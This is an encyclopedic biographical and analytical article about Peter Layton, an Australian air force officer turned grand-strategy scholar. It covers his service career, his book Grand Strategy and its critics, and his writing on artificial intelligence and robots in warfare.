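# Peter Layton: Air Force Officer, Grand Strategy Scholar and Defence Writer

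## Air force career and move into research

Peter Layton is an Australian writer on strategy and defence. He served as an officer in the Royal Australian Air Force, reached the rank of Group Captain (equivalent to an army colonel), and later earned a doctorate in grand strategy. He is now a Visiting Fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute in Brisbane. He writes mostly about how states plan for the long term, artificial intelligence and robots in war, and Australian defence policy.

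Layton's work has military readers in Australia and the United States. He wrote *A New Direction for Australian Air Power* (2016) to explain the uses of armed drones at the direction of Air Marshal Leo Davies, then Chief of Air Force, who endorsed the paper's views in a preamble. The Australian Defence College published his study of AI in combat, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), with a disclaimer that the views were his own. In December 2018 he took questions about his book *Grand Strategy* from Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a US Defense Department programme that brings outside specialists to military planners, according to NSI's *Grand Strategy* (2018). A US Defense Department website also hosts his 2024 article on the RAAF's future.

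### The service career

The fullest public account of his air force years is one sentence in *Dr. Peter Layton*, an undated profile. It says his experience includes flying fast jets and maritime patrol aircraft, force development, major equipment projects and a posting as a defence attaché. Fast jets are fighters and strike aircraft. Maritime patrol aircraft are slower, fly much further, and are used to monitor shipping and hunt submarines. Force development is staff work to decide what a service will need years ahead, and equipment projects are the purchases that follow.

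*Peter Layton*, a profile from the Queensland branch of the Australian Institute of International Affairs, has nearly the same sentence. Neither profile includes a date, a squadron, an aircraft type or the country where he was attaché, and they may not list the parts of his career in chronological order.

Most other profiles use a shorter text that leaves out the flying and the attaché post. The versions from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs match word for word. *Peter Layton*, on the shipping trade site Baird Maritime, differs only in the list of his current posts. Layton probably supplied the text himself, as contributors and speakers normally do. If so, these profiles all repeat his own account and can't independently confirm it.

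That is less damaging than it may sound. Group Captain J. Laroche used much the same text to introduce Layton at a RAAF conference in 2026, describing him as a retired Group Captain with long experience in force structure. The Department of Defence printed another version of the biography in Layton's 2021 paper. Both institutions were in a good position to notice a false claim about rank or service, and Layton would have been unlikely to make one to an air force audience. But neither Laroche nor the 2021 biography mentions fast jets, maritime patrol or an attaché post, so those details depend on the two undated profiles.

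Sources also describe his service status differently. He is a RAAF Reserve Group Captain in the 2021 paper, a retired Group Captain according to the Lowy Institute, and a former Group Captain in Small Wars Journal's *Peter Layton*. These descriptions are compatible, since an officer can leave the permanent air force, serve part-time in the Reserve and stop later, and people often call an officer "retired" once full-time service ends. No profile gives a date for either step.

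The only real conflict over Layton's rank comes from an invitation to a lunch at the Brisbane Club in November 2023, hosted by the Australian Institute for Progress (AIP), a think tank. In the invitation, *Australian Grand Strategies in a Time of Real or Imagined War* (2023), AIP's executive director, Graham Young, called Layton a retired Wing Commander, one rank below Group Captain. *Australian grand strategies in a time of real and imagined wars* (2023), AIP's other notice for the same event, has "Group Captain (rtd)". "Wing Commander" is almost certainly a slip, and Young also got the title of Layton's book wrong.

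### Force structure and attaché work

Every substantial version of Layton's biography features force structure prominently. The term covers both the mix of people, units and equipment that a military keeps and the planning that decides that mix. Planners start from the wars a government thinks it might have to fight. They work out what the forces would have to do in those wars, how many units that would take, and then what aircrew, bases, spare parts and money the units would need over several decades. Money spent on a fighter squadron can't be spent on something else, and equipment takes so long to order and build that a wrong guess about the next war is hard to correct once that war has begun.

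Layton's conference talk *Heterogenous Air Power at War* (2026) is a good example of this way of thinking. He began with the assumption behind Cold War air forces. From 1953, he said, Western planners expected any great war with the Soviet Union to open with a brief conventional phase and then go nuclear. There would be no time to replace lost aircraft and therefore no need for the factories to do it, so "one-shot air forces" suited the plan. He then considered a great-power war that lasts for years. In such a war, an air force has to be able to replace its losses, so the key measure is the production rate.

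By Layton's figures, the F-35 line, the fastest for any Western combat aircraft, produces 13 aircraft a month, and each takes 18 months to build. France's Rafale is built at a rate of nearly three a month and the European Typhoon at just over one. Each month in mid-2025, Russia was making about two combat aircraft, some 60 cruise missiles, 7,100 long-range Shahed-type attack drones and more than 170,000 small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. Personnel are also a bottleneck, since combat aircrew train for years, while Ukrainian courses train first-person-view drone pilots in about 36 days. Layton concluded that air forces preparing for a long war should become a mix of crewed aircraft, rockets, missiles and drones, with crewed aircraft no longer at the centre.

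Layton raised the obvious objection that a crewed aircraft can return and fly again, whereas most drones and missiles can be used only once. He answered that a major war uses up everything, including crewed aircraft, and that only crewed aircraft cannot be built as fast as they are lost. This argument is persuasive about replacement but weaker as a comparison of fighting value, because a small drone and an F-35 do different jobs, and counting units cannot show how many drones would make up for one F-35.

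In Layton's account of Israel's 12-day air war with Iran in June 2025, drones flew some 70 per cent of the hours in Israel's offensive air operations. They could search for missile launchers over western Iran with a fair chance of surviving only because Israel had first attacked the air defences, using F-35s to gather electronic intelligence, ballistic missiles fired from F-15s and F-16s, and covert teams on the ground. By his count, those attacks destroyed about 80 of the 100 surface-to-air missile systems in the areas concerned. Layton had written in 2016 that armed drones work best where air defences are limited or suppressed, and that they complement manned aircraft. The Iranian case supports both points. But he had then presented drones as an addition to a crewed air force, and by 2026 he presented crewed aircraft as one means among many.

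Layton did some of his force structure work at the Pentagon, and it earned him the US Secretary of Defense's Exceptional Public Service Medal. The biographies agree on this, though some shorten the medal's name. They don't give the year, the office he worked in, the terms on which an Australian worked there, the subject of the planning or the medal's citation. The award is plausible, and the Australian Department of Defence printed the claim in the 2021 paper, but it has no visible source apart from the biography.

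Layton also served as a defence attaché, an officer who works in an embassy and deals with the host country's armed forces. Attachés report home on those forces, advise the ambassador on military questions, and arrange visits, exercises and sometimes equipment sales. They see up close how military ties fit in with everything else that two governments want from each other, a subject close to that of Layton's later doctorate. There is no country or date on record for his posting, so it is impossible to say what he saw of this or how much it influenced him.

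### From officer to researcher

The earliest dated item in the biographies is from 2006, when Layton won the Trench Gascoigne Essay Prize of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, according to his Lowy Institute profile. According to RUSI's *Trench Gascoigne Essay Prize 2026* (2026), the competition dates back to 1874, and Colonel Frederick Trench-Gascoigne, a soldier and landowner, endowed it to encourage military officers to write. Judges look for originality and strength of argument, among other things.

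RUSI's online list of past winners starts in 2018, so it cannot confirm the 2006 award. Isaby (2008) reported in the *Daily Telegraph* that the British MP Julian Lewis had won for the second time in three years, having first won in 2005. That puts Lewis's second win in 2007, so Layton could have won in 2006, but it does not confirm that he did.

Layton's move into research is easier to date, because author notes are usually written when an article is published. In August 2012 the *RUSI Journal* published his *The Idea of Grand Strategy* (2012), a contribution to a debate about British strategy-making. In about February 2014 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website published his *Towards an unmanned air combat capability (part 2)* (2014). Its author note described him as an independent researcher completing a PhD on grand strategy at the University of New South Wales, so he had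 probably left full-time service by then. The cover of the September 2016 paper lists him as "Dr Peter Layton".

The same 2014 note lists him as a former associate professor at the US National Defense University, the Defense Department's institution in Washington for senior officers and officials. *Towards an unmanned air combat capability (part 1)* carries a similar note. He therefore taught there before 2014, although how long before is unclear. Later biographies place him at the university's Eisenhower School for National Security and Resource Strategy, which teaches how a country finds the money, industry and people for its defence. The school took that name only in 2012; it was previously the Industrial College of the Armed Forces. Either Layton taught there around the time of the change or the biographies apply the new name to an earlier job.

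He also held a fellowship at the European University Institute, a postgraduate research university that European governments set up in Fiesole, near Florence. *Dr. Peter Layton* links the fellowship to his academic studies but gives no year or subject.

His present posts are affiliations, and the profiles do not show whether any of them is paid. He is a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute, the part of Griffith University that studies the politics, economics and security of Asia and the Pacific. Visiting fellows there are outside researchers with a formal link to the university but no permanent academic job. NSI listed him at Griffith in December 2018, though the speaker line on the same page has "New America", an American think tank, beside his name. Griffith's blog confirms the fellowship in its introduction to Layton's *Contested skies*, an article on air superiority. He is also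 an associate fellow at RUSI, a title the institute gives to outside experts who contribute to its work without joining the staff.

The third post is a fellowship of the Australian Security Leaders Climate Group (ASLCG). ASLCG says former senior military and intelligence leaders formed it in 2021 because they thought governments did not understand how climate change would affect security. It lists a former Chief of the Defence Force among its leading members. Pearls and Irritations (2025) describes its aim as making climate "an immediate security priority". Layton therefore cannot have become a fellow before 2021, and the biography in his January 2021 paper does not mention the group.

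Anyone filling the remaining gaps will need to avoid confusing him with other people called Peter Layton. The National Library of Australia's entry for the 2016 paper lists him as "Layton, Peter B.", and APO's *Peter Layton*, an Australian policy library's list of his papers, gives "Peter B. Layton" as an alternative name. His name may also be misspelt, as in the RAAF's transcript of the 2026 talk, where Laroche introduces "Dr Peter Leighton". No squadron record, dated posting or honours-list entry that clearly belongs to him has come to light. A record with only the name "Peter Layton", without an initial or air force rank, would not be enough to identify him.

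## The doctorate and the book Grand Strategy

Layton's earliest known writing on grand strategy is a six-page article in the *RUSI Journal* in 2012. He argued that people too often treat grand strategy as another word for strategy, and so miss its wider scope, its role in combining different kinds of policy, and its aim of shaping the future. Scholars disagreed about what the term meant. In *The Mythology of Grand Strategy*, Milevski (2012) found that some used it for a country's goals and the best use of its military power, and others for a framework broader than foreign policy as a whole.

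### The definition

Layton defines grand strategy most fully in *Defining Grand Strategy*, an article published in The Strategy Bridge in about 2020. He describes it as "the art of developing and applying diverse forms of power" effectively and efficiently to try to "purposefully change the relationship" between two or more "intelligent and adaptive entities". The 2018 book has nearly the same sentence, but with "order" in place of "relationship", according to Minar (2018) in *SWJ Book Review*. The change matters little, because Layton uses "order" to mean the settled rules and arrangements between particular states.

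He built the definition from a model by Arthur Lykke, a US Army War College author, who defined strategy as the sum of ends (the objectives), ways (the courses of action) and means (the instruments of power). In *Rethinking Grand Strategy*, Layton (2018) instead proposed that ends equal ways plus means. He later admitted that such unlike things cannot literally be added. In practice, his version means that a strategy may fail for reasons other than a shortage of means, and that a government with little money may still reach its goal by using what it has more cleverly.

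"Grand" means that both the ends and the means are broader. The end is a better relationship with a particular state or group, one that outlasts the immediate conflict. Layton took this idea from the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart. He distrusts "the national interest" as an end because people can claim it for any policy and cannot tell when a country has achieved it. The means are diplomacy, information, military force and economics, which staff colleges shorten to DIME.

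A government also has to build these means, which takes people, money, materiel, legitimacy at home and goodwill abroad. This half of the definition is close to Layton's earlier work on force structure. Following the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, he uses the Cold War as his example. The Soviet Union put military preparation so far ahead of everything else that it damaged the society paying for it, while the United States limited what it took from society and relied on private firms for its weapons.

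Layton calls grand strategy an art because the other side adapts, so a move that worked once may not work again. For the same reason, he describes grand strategies as having a life cycle in which they arise, change as their makers learn, and end.

Miller (2016), in *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane*, had already objected to definitions this wide. He argued that coordinating an entire nation's resources is unachievable and that trying could accidentally militarise domestic policy. He would limit grand strategy to planning across the whole of government, while Layton includes the whole nation. Friedberg's comparison partly answers Miller on Layton's behalf, since a grand strategy can also involve a government taking less from society, but it doesn't address Miller's doubt that anyone could coordinate so much.

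### The thesis

In his University of New South Wales thesis, *Improving Thinking About Grand Strategy*, Layton took up the American political scientist Alexander George's question of how theories of international relations can help policymakers. Layton agreed with George that scholars should produce knowledge policymakers could use, but thought this was very hard to do. His solution was to work at a higher level of abstraction, with three broad types of grand strategy that a busy official could remember.

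He first asked what a policymaker needs a grand strategy for, and answered that it should create deliberate change and build the power to bring that change about. He then turned three theories into three types:

- Offensive realism holds that states compete for power and that the stronger side gets its way. This became denial, which uses superior military and economic power to deter or physically stop an opponent.
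- New liberalism explains a state's behaviour by which of its domestic groups prevail. This became engagement, which supports useful groups inside the other state so that they win its internal arguments.
- Agentic constructivism holds that people can change what a society thinks is proper by promoting new ideas. This became reform.

Layton described each type as a "schema", a mental template for thinking about a problem. He put the schemas into poliheuristic choice, a model of how officials decide. In this model, officials first reject any option that fails a test they won't compromise on, which is often political survival at home. They then compare the benefits and drawbacks of the rest. For instance, a government whose voters would not accept a war would reject a denial strategy that risked one, even if it looked good otherwise, and then weigh engagement against reform.

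Finally, he tested the schemas against nine historical cases. He concluded that the process applied to real events, that it was useful to great powers, lesser powers and non-state actors, and that it met George's requirements. He also warned against planning by historical analogy and against mixing theories to suit the occasion. The university embargoed the thesis until November 2015.

### The book and its nine cases

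Layton self-published *Grand Strategy* in July 2018. The book is about 270 pages long and, like the thesis, has three types and nine cases, very probably the same nine. None of its reviewers mentions poliheuristic choice, so the book may devote less space to that part of the thesis. The dates below come from Minar.

| Type | How it should work | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Superior power deters or stops the other side | United States against Iraq (1991–1992); Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka (1990–2002); Soviet détente (1965–1980) |
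| Engagement | Useful groups in the other state gain influence | US aid to rebuild Europe, the Marshall Plan (1947–1952); Iran and Hezbollah (1982–2006); British appeasement (1934–1939) |
| Reform | New ideas replace old ones | British campaign in the Malayan Emergency (1948–1960); landmine ban campaign (1992–1999); US regime change in Iraq (2002–2003) |

The landmine campaign shows how reform should work. In Layton's sequence, an old idea must first collapse. The strategist then wins over the people whose opinions a society follows, and supports them until enough others agree for the rest to follow quickly.

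James Griffin writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Grand Strategy* that the campaign was well timed because it began amid the optimism that followed the Cold War. It drew its power from non-governmental organisations around the world and from funders such as the Open Society Institute, and used that power to shame governments into cutting or giving up their stockpiles. The campaign was loosely organised. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, an account on the Nobel Prize website, describes regular meetings that ended in concrete, achievable plans, after which each group did whatever suited its own mandate and country. In 1997 the coalition concluded the Ottawa Treaty, a comprehensive ban on anti-personnel mines. *Changing History* (2017) notes that such a ban had seemed impossible less than a decade earlier. The success was partial, because the United States, Russia and China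 did not join.

This case fits Layton's definition well, since a coalition without an army built up power and changed what many governments would accept. It fits less clearly under reform alone, because the coalition included states as well as campaigners, and working with governments that already wanted a ban looks a lot like engagement.

British appeasement is the case of failed engagement. Layton (2018), in *To Engage China, or Balance It*, described how British policymakers decided in early 1934 to concentrate on Germany. They believed that four groups held power there: the officer corps, the economic officials and businessmen, the Nazi party and the SS. They also believed that moderates and extremists within these groups were competing for influence over Hitler, whom they considered a relative moderate.

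Britain therefore tried to strengthen the moderates. It accepted German troops in the Rhineland and the annexation of Austria and the Sudetenland, reasoning that Germans had fair complaints about the Versailles treaty. It encouraged trade, and until late August 1939 it gave export credits to firms dealing with Germany. British officials courted Hjalmar Schacht, the central banker and economics minister, who told them that economic concessions helped him against his rivals. They also approached Field Marshal von Blomberg, the war minister, although he strongly supported expansion.

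At the same time Britain rearmed. Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that the government was trying "to drive two horses abreast, conciliation and rearmament". Layton thinks the combination was incoherent, because British trade and credit helped pay for the German forces that Britain was arming against. Reginald McKenna, chairman of the Midland Bank, campaigned against economic concessions for this reason in 1936. The Foreign Office replied that the concessions "strengthened the peace party". Layton also attributes the failure to Britain's misreading of the German leaders and its neglect of possible allies.

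Griffin draws a simpler lesson from the book's account, that engagement needs a partner inside or outside the target state who is strong enough to overthrow its rulers or at least balance them. Britain had no such partner in Germany, which may be enough to explain the failure without any incoherence in its strategy. The case can't show which explanation is right, because Britain tried engagement and rearmament together.

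Even so, Layton (2019), in *Grand Strategy Alternatives*, drew a general rule from it, warning that blending types may lead to incoherence and failure. The only support he cited was his appeasement article. Layton (2025), in *Time to change Australia’s grand strategies*, described Australia as nonetheless combining two types, balance of power and engagement, and proposed replacing both. The appeasement article also opens by comparing 1930s Germany with modern China, which is odd because his thesis warned against historical analogies. He used the comparison mainly as a caution, but it still depends on the two countries being alike in the ways that matter.

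### When to do without one

The book's last chapter covers two alternatives to grand strategy. Risk management limits the damage if something bad happens, as insurance does. Opportunism means waiting for something good to happen and taking advantage of it. Neither requires a government to define the future it wants, so both suit cases where it can't. Layton suggested that the United States might handle terrorism through risk management, since it could reduce the harm from attacks without trying to rid the world of them. In *Building an Australian grand strategy*, he gives Australia's decision to join the American project to remake Iraq as an example of opportunism. The drawback of opportunism is that someone else then determines the country's future.

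This advice makes the method more credible because it excludes the many problems that don't call for a grand strategy. It also gives officials a fairly clear test. If they cannot say what relationship they want with the other side, they should not claim to have a grand strategy.

### Whether nine cases can validate the method

Layton's nine cases show that his three labels can describe very different actors, from the Soviet Union to a coalition of charities. He also included failures, which guards against the easiest kind of cherry-picking. But the cases can't validate the method he invented, because he chose and classified them himself and knew how each had ended before he explained why. No reviewer mentions anyone classifying them independently. Another person might well have classed the landmine campaign as engagement and placed appeasement under two types at once. Griffin found Soviet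 détente a weaker example of denial than the other two.

The larger problem is that Layton designed the process to help officials think, but no official used it in any of the nine cases. At most, the cases test whether his types describe past strategies. Testing the process itself would mean giving it to one group of planners but not another, then having outsiders judge each group's options.

*Disentangling Grand Strategy* (2018) argues that scholars in the field should derive testable propositions from their theories and assess them rigorously. It finds that the current debate meets few if any of its conditions, so Layton's work is not unusually weak in this respect. He does offer some testable propositions, such as that a denial strategy will not change people's deeply held norms. Germany and Japan after 1945 look like counterexamples, since both societies changed profoundly after military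 defeat. Layton could reply that the occupations were separate reform strategies, but unless scholars classify each strategy in advance, the same reply could explain away any counterexample.

### Twenty-two options for China and Russia

*Rethinking US Grand Strategy* (2019) was Layton's most thorough use of the method on a current problem. He wrote it for Strategic Multilayer Assessment, the Pentagon programme that had questioned him about the book a few months earlier. He criticised American thinking for narrowing to "balancing", or matching or exceeding a rival's power. He thought this a poor choice against China, which might eventually outspend the United States.

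To produce a wider range of options, Layton linked each type of grand strategy to the kinds of international order it could build. Denial can build a balance of power, a concert in which great powers manage the system together, or the dominance of a single state. Engagement can build deep economic interdependence, shared rules and institutions, or a peace among trading democracies. Reform can build new norms or new national identities. Applied to China, these eight orders gave twelve options because some came in two versions.

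Six of the twelve were denial strategies. The United States could balance China alone or with allies, join a concert with China or form one without it, lead a bloc of its own, or withdraw and let China lead one. One of the four engagement options was a bargain modelled on the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, in which the Soviet Union accepted human rights norms in return for recognition of Europe's post-war division. The United States would endorse some Chinese territorial claims, and China would make human rights commitments that might later strengthen dissenters. The two reform options were to encourage a Chinese norm against threatening others, and to encourage China to see itself as an established power with no need to feel like a victim.

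Layton set out ten options for US strategy towards Russia, leaving out a second version of interdependence and any Russian-led bloc. He also suggested that Washington might do without a Russia strategy and simply limit the damage Moscow could cause.

The paper is useful as a stimulus. A planner who thinks only of deterrence will find options in it that he or she would probably have missed, and Layton is frank about their drawbacks. A concert that included China, for example, could gradually push the United States out of the region without a war. But Layton recommended none of the twenty-two options, and for brevity he left out the building of power, although it is half of his definition of grand strategy. He also did not take the second step of the thesis here, which was to discard the options that no American government could accept. Endorsing Chinese territorial claims would be an early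 candidate for removal. He argued that the options were more than products of imagination because they came from established theories. The theories do supply the kinds of order, but Layton supplied most of the content, including which Chinese norm to change.

### Reviews of the book

The reviews were favourable. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Lyle of the US Air Force, writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, praised the book as compact and readable. He especially valued its advice on when not to use the framework, and its distinction between problems that suit planning by objectives and messier ones that need a looser approach. Minar also recommended the book, but argued that "problem-solving" is too narrow a description because a goal need not be a problem, and that the book should have said more about the expansive goals that make grand strategy necessary. *Peter Layton, Grand Strategy* (Ćutić,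 2022) adds little independent support, because much of it repeats Minar's review almost word for word and its closing paragraph praises a text on joint operations that is plainly not Layton's book.

Griffin, then an undergraduate, made the boldest claim, that the book was "the West's first intellectual foray" into the theoretical nature of grand strategy. He went through Lukas Milevski's history of the subject, found only Layton credited with pioneering this work, and then spent months and a few hundred dollars on further reading. But his claim depends on a narrow idea of theory. Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller were explaining in the 1920s what grand strategy is, and Layton's own definition relies on both. Griffin also set aside William Martel's book on theory and practice because it drew its patterns from history. Layton was more plausibly one of the first, and perhaps the first, to turn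 international relations theories into a general procedure for choosing a grand strategy. Lyle's finding that most writers don't attempt a general theory of the practice gives this narrower claim some support.

Lyle's review also quotes the historian Williamson Murray, who compared grand strategy to French peasant soup, a mixture "for which no recipe can possibly exist". Murray was writing about the subject in general, before Layton's book appeared, but if he was right, there is some doubt about the book's project. Layton's defence is that he offers less than a recipe. He wrote that the process is "only to help people structure their initial thinking", and that the rest depends on context and judgement. This is a good answer for the three types, which work as a checklist. It is less convincing for his firmer rules, such as the warning against blending, because they are prescriptive, as a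 recipe is.

The Forge's *What Australia’s grand strategy and how can its success be judged*, an essay on an Australian Defence website, adopts the definition. Other scholars are still developing their own guidance, including Marina Henke, whose framework for designing grand strategy appeared in 2025, according to Hertie School's *Rethinking strategy in a time of global upheaval* (2025).

### The exchange with Jim Molan

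The sharpest public criticism of Layton's approach was about his June 2020 blog post, *Designing an Australian grand strategy for China*. In it, he argued that Australia should plan around economic interdependence, "not security issues", and take account of China's technological ambitions and growing unpredictability.

Jim Molan, a senator and retired army major general, welcomed the attention to grand strategy but thought the post took far too kind a view of Beijing. In *Op-Ed*, Molan pointed to hacking, intellectual property theft and bullying, and warned that "a strategy based on hope is very dangerous". He wanted Australia to keep trading with China, but from a position of economic, diplomatic, social and military strength. He also wanted new government machinery for making such a strategy, because he thought the existing cabinet committee was too narrow.

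Molan unfairly took Layton's factors to imply trust in China, and gave the third as China's preference for bilateral economic ties. The post's third factor was in fact unpredictability, and Open Forum's reprint, *Building a grand strategy for China*, includes Layton's warning that China might later break its agreements. Molan's point about security was better supported, because the post had explicitly moved security out of the centre.

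In *Op-Ed*, Layton conceded that Molan had an important point, but replied that economics could form the core of a strategy, with diplomacy, information and military force in support. He argued that China has to trade to keep living standards rising, which leaves it open to outside pressure. A wartime blockade would hurt China only if it still depended on imports. He suggested reducing China's stockpiles of Australian iron ore so that the country would feel any interruption in supply sooner. The armed forces could help by building ties with other middle powers in the region and by learning to counter coercion short of war.

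The reply shows that an economic strategy need not be soft. It also blurs the lines between Layton's types, since threatening a country's supplies is closer to denial than to engagement, and his hope that Chinese students and tourists would take democratic ideas home is a form of reform. Layton acknowledged but did not resolve the problem that China was using Australian minerals to build a bigger military than Australia ever could. McKenna had raised much the same objection about trade with Germany in 1936.

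## Papers and a book on artificial intelligence and robots in war

Layton's writing on AI is mostly about what armed forces should buy and how they should fight with it, so it is closer to his force structure work than to his doctorate. His main ideas date from 2018 to 2021, when AI could do much less than it can now.

### Doing things better or doing better things

In *Algorithmic Warfare*, a paper for the RAAF's Air Power Development Centre, Layton (2018) asked whether AI would let armed forces "do things better" or "do better things". Using AI to sort drone footage faster is an example of the first, and using it to fight in a way no crewed force could is an example of the second. A month later, he raised the question for a wider audience in *Duelling Algorithms* (2018).

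The term "algorithmic warfare" came from Project Maven, a US Defense Department effort to analyse large volumes of data with AI. Layton preferred this term because people in defence debates were confusing technologies, such as machine learning, with the abilities they might give a force, such as autonomy.

He began by distinguishing programmed machines from machines that learn. The Harpoon anti-ship missile of the 1970s could fly low for several minutes, analyse its own radar picture, choose a ship and attack it. But programmers had written every step, and the same input always produced the same output. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from data. It gives a best guess, which may be different next time, and its makers often cannot explain the answer. Layton thought users could have either the most accurate answers or answers they understood, but not both. He also reported a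 concern that the machines in American research into "explainable" AI might simply learn to give explanations that people like.

In its official summary of *Algorithmic Warfare*, the Air Power Development Centre predicted that AI would bring "machine-speed hyperwar and massed intelligent swarms" and irrevocably change the character of war. By 2021 Layton was more cautious. In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, he expected AI to "enable the battlefield, not remake it" in the short to medium term, helping forces do the same things better, although he did not rule out a more fundamental change. At the end of his chapter on land war, he acknowledged that he had mostly added AI to traditional forces and had not examined what a force built around it from the start might look like.

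### Find and fool

Layton based the 2021 paper on three premises. He took AI to be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that would spread into most military machines and that rivals would also have. He considered only narrow AI because general AI appeared to be "several decades away", citing a 2019 survey of experts. He also expected AI to work best in human–machine teams.

He derived "find and fool" from these. Machine learning is very good at finding hidden things in a cluttered background, and much faster than people. It is also easy to deceive, and works badly when conditions differ from its training. Each side will therefore use AI to find the other, and decoys, jamming and false signals to defeat the other's search.

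In Layton's general concept for defence, the defender scatters large numbers of cheap sensors, well before any fighting, across the area an enemy would have to cross. The sensors process their own data and send on the important parts. AI at a central site combines the reports, picks out military movement and predicts what the enemy will do next. A human commander approves the targets, and long-range guns, missiles or drones attack them. Meanwhile, uncrewed vehicles jam the enemy's sensors and broadcast false signals.

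Layton called this cycle "sense–predict–agree–act", with a person responsible for the "agree" step. He contrasted it with the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, which he thought was backward-looking because it starts from something that has already happened. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, since predictions also come from past data.

The attacker has the advantage of choosing when and where to attack. It can mass uncrewed vehicles at one point, accept heavy losses among them to open a gap, and send many small human–machine units through, because a single large force would be too easy to find. Layton admitted that supplying these units deep in hostile territory would be difficult, and was particularly concerned about recovering their wounded.

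In *The Artificial Intelligence Battlespace*, a shorter version of the argument published by RUSI, he suggested that a "balance of confusion" might replace the balance of power. Each side would spend long periods working out which of thousands of apparent targets were real before a short, sharp exchange of fire. This gave him a reason to doubt the "hyperwar" of the 2018 summary, because fighting at machine speed requires more accurate targeting than a battlefield full of decoys would allow.

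### The concept at sea

The sea chapter shows most clearly how the idea would work. Modern warships are fragile and generally have to return to port to reload their missiles. The American naval tactician Wayne Hughes concluded that a fleet should above all "attack effectively first", but the hard part has always been finding the enemy.

Layton thought cheap sensors would change this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing small floats that could detect nearby ships and report by satellite. They cost about US$500 each in orders of 50,000, so a field of that many would cost about $25 million and last about a year. AI could combine their reports with those of gliders, uncrewed boats, small satellites and patrol aircraft to make a "digital ocean", a model of everything on a stretch of sea in close to real time. Layton considered this practical for enclosed waters such as the South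 China Sea but difficult for whole oceans.

A captain would then have to assume that the enemy knew where the ship was, and Hughes's rule might become "defend effectively first". Warships could cluster to combine their missile defences. They could also scatter, so that an attack on one did not endanger the rest, and share radar data over a network. Further out, layers of sensors and uncrewed vessels would watch for submarines.

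Deception would matter as much as detection. Several uncrewed boats might leave port with a warship, each transmitting a copy of the warship's electronic or acoustic signature. Others could fill the area with false contacts. In an article based on the chapter, Layton asked readers to imagine a thousand "valid" targets, only a few of them real.

Layton proposed a chain of three ships for attack. A stealthy uncrewed vessel would go furthest forward to find the enemy. A small crewed warship behind it would control the vessel and relay its data to a large crewed ship, which would stay well back and fire long-range missiles. Two short radio links are more likely to get through jamming than one long one. The middle ship would also carry a few missiles in case the link to the rear failed. Uncrewed vessels are also easy to steal. Layton noted that China had seized and later returned an American sea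 glider, and that Houthi forces had captured a US Navy underwater vehicle off Yemen in 2018.

The case for large numbers of cheap machines depends partly on Lanchester's square law, which Layton applied to both sea and air combat. Under this law, when both sides can aim at individual targets, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 20 aircraft fight 10 of equal quality, the larger side destroys all ten and loses about three, because its remaining strength is 20² − 10² = 300, and the square root of 300 is about 17.

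But the square law applies only when both sides can see what they are shooting at. If deception works as well as Layton expected, much of the fire will in effect be unaimed. Lanchester had a separate law for unaimed fire, under which the larger side would lose ten aircraft in the same fight. Extra machines would still help, and could serve as decoys, but they would help less than the square law predicts.

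### Land and air

On land, Layton used the military writer Robert Leonhard's idea of "interchangeability warfare", in which a force stays near a central position and uses long-range firepower instead of moving. His main example was Zelenopillya, near the Russian border, where small drones appeared over a Ukrainian brigade early on 11 July 2014. Russian rockets soon followed. Within five minutes they had destroyed the equipment of two understrength battalions and killed about 30 soldiers.

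AI would make such attacks faster, so troops would have to disperse and hide. Robots would partly make up for the troops' small numbers. According to early estimates that Layton cited, a platoon with drones and ground robots could control about 75 square kilometres instead of one. The weak point would be the depot that stores the ammunition and repairs the robots. It is large and hard to move, and both sides would need one.

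*AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air*, a short version of Layton's air concept on a US Air Force website, follows the same pattern. Defenders would add large numbers of small sensors to their radars. They could also send up drones to imitate fighters, or to harass attacking aircraft until they run short of fuel. Some of these drones would not need weapons. Attackers would first send drones towards enemy air defences to make them switch on their radars and reveal their positions. Crewed aircraft would then go in among a crowd of drones. Layton advised against relying on armed drones to choose their own targets deep in enemy territory, because jamming could cut them off from human control and AI handled changing situations poorly.

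Israel's air war with Iran in June 2025 supports part of this concept, since Israel attacked the air defences before relying on drones. But crewed aircraft and covert teams did much of the dangerous early work, whereas Layton had proposed in 2021 that drones probe the defences first.

### Robots and military revolutions

In *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, Rossiter and Layton (2024) asked the broader question of whether robots will bring about a military revolution. Ash Rossiter is an associate professor of international security at Khalifa University in the United Arab Emirates. In the book, a robot is a physical machine with sensors, a computer and parts that let it move or act on its surroundings. It need not be autonomous.

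The two authors wanted to counter the hype about military robots. They argued that there is no agreed threshold for a military revolution and that it is hard to credit a victory to a single technology. Napoleon's army, for example, owed its success more to organisation, morale and command than to better equipment. Robots also depend on several technologies that are developing together, so their full effect may come gradually.

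Armed forces are slow to change, too, because they are bureaucracies built to do established tasks in a regular way. They accept a new technology more readily if it seems to improve what they already do. The Italian air power theorist Giulio Douhet understood this when he called in 1921 for an auxiliary air arm to support armies and navies. He later admitted that he had toned down his real views to avoid opposing his superiors too strongly.

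Rossiter and Layton therefore expected forces to take longer to absorb robots than many analysts think, although a serious defeat could speed up the process, as it did in Prussia after 1806. This is a second reason, besides the limits of AI, that forces will probably start by doing the same things better. They also questioned whether the first country to use a new technology gains much, since others can copy and improve on it. In his articles on the 2021 paper, Layton had suggested that the first-mover advantage in military AI might be "considerable".

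Lieutenant Colonel Tyler Hughes of the US Air Force identified the book's two main predictions in his Air University Press review, *Warfare in the Robotics Age*. In the near to medium term, robots will replace some of the people in combat, and they will probably be small, autonomous, fairly dispensable and used in swarms. The Russian drone production figures in Layton's 2026 talk strongly support "small" and "dispensable". They are much weaker evidence for autonomous swarms or for large savings in people, because most of those drones were first-person-view models, each of which needs a pilot.

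The book also covers legal and ethical concerns about robotic weapons. Hughes listed the political concerns it raises: a robotics arms race, small rich states gaining an advantage over larger ones, and terrorist groups acquiring powerful weapons. War might also become more common if sending robots instead of soldiers weakened moral opposition to it.

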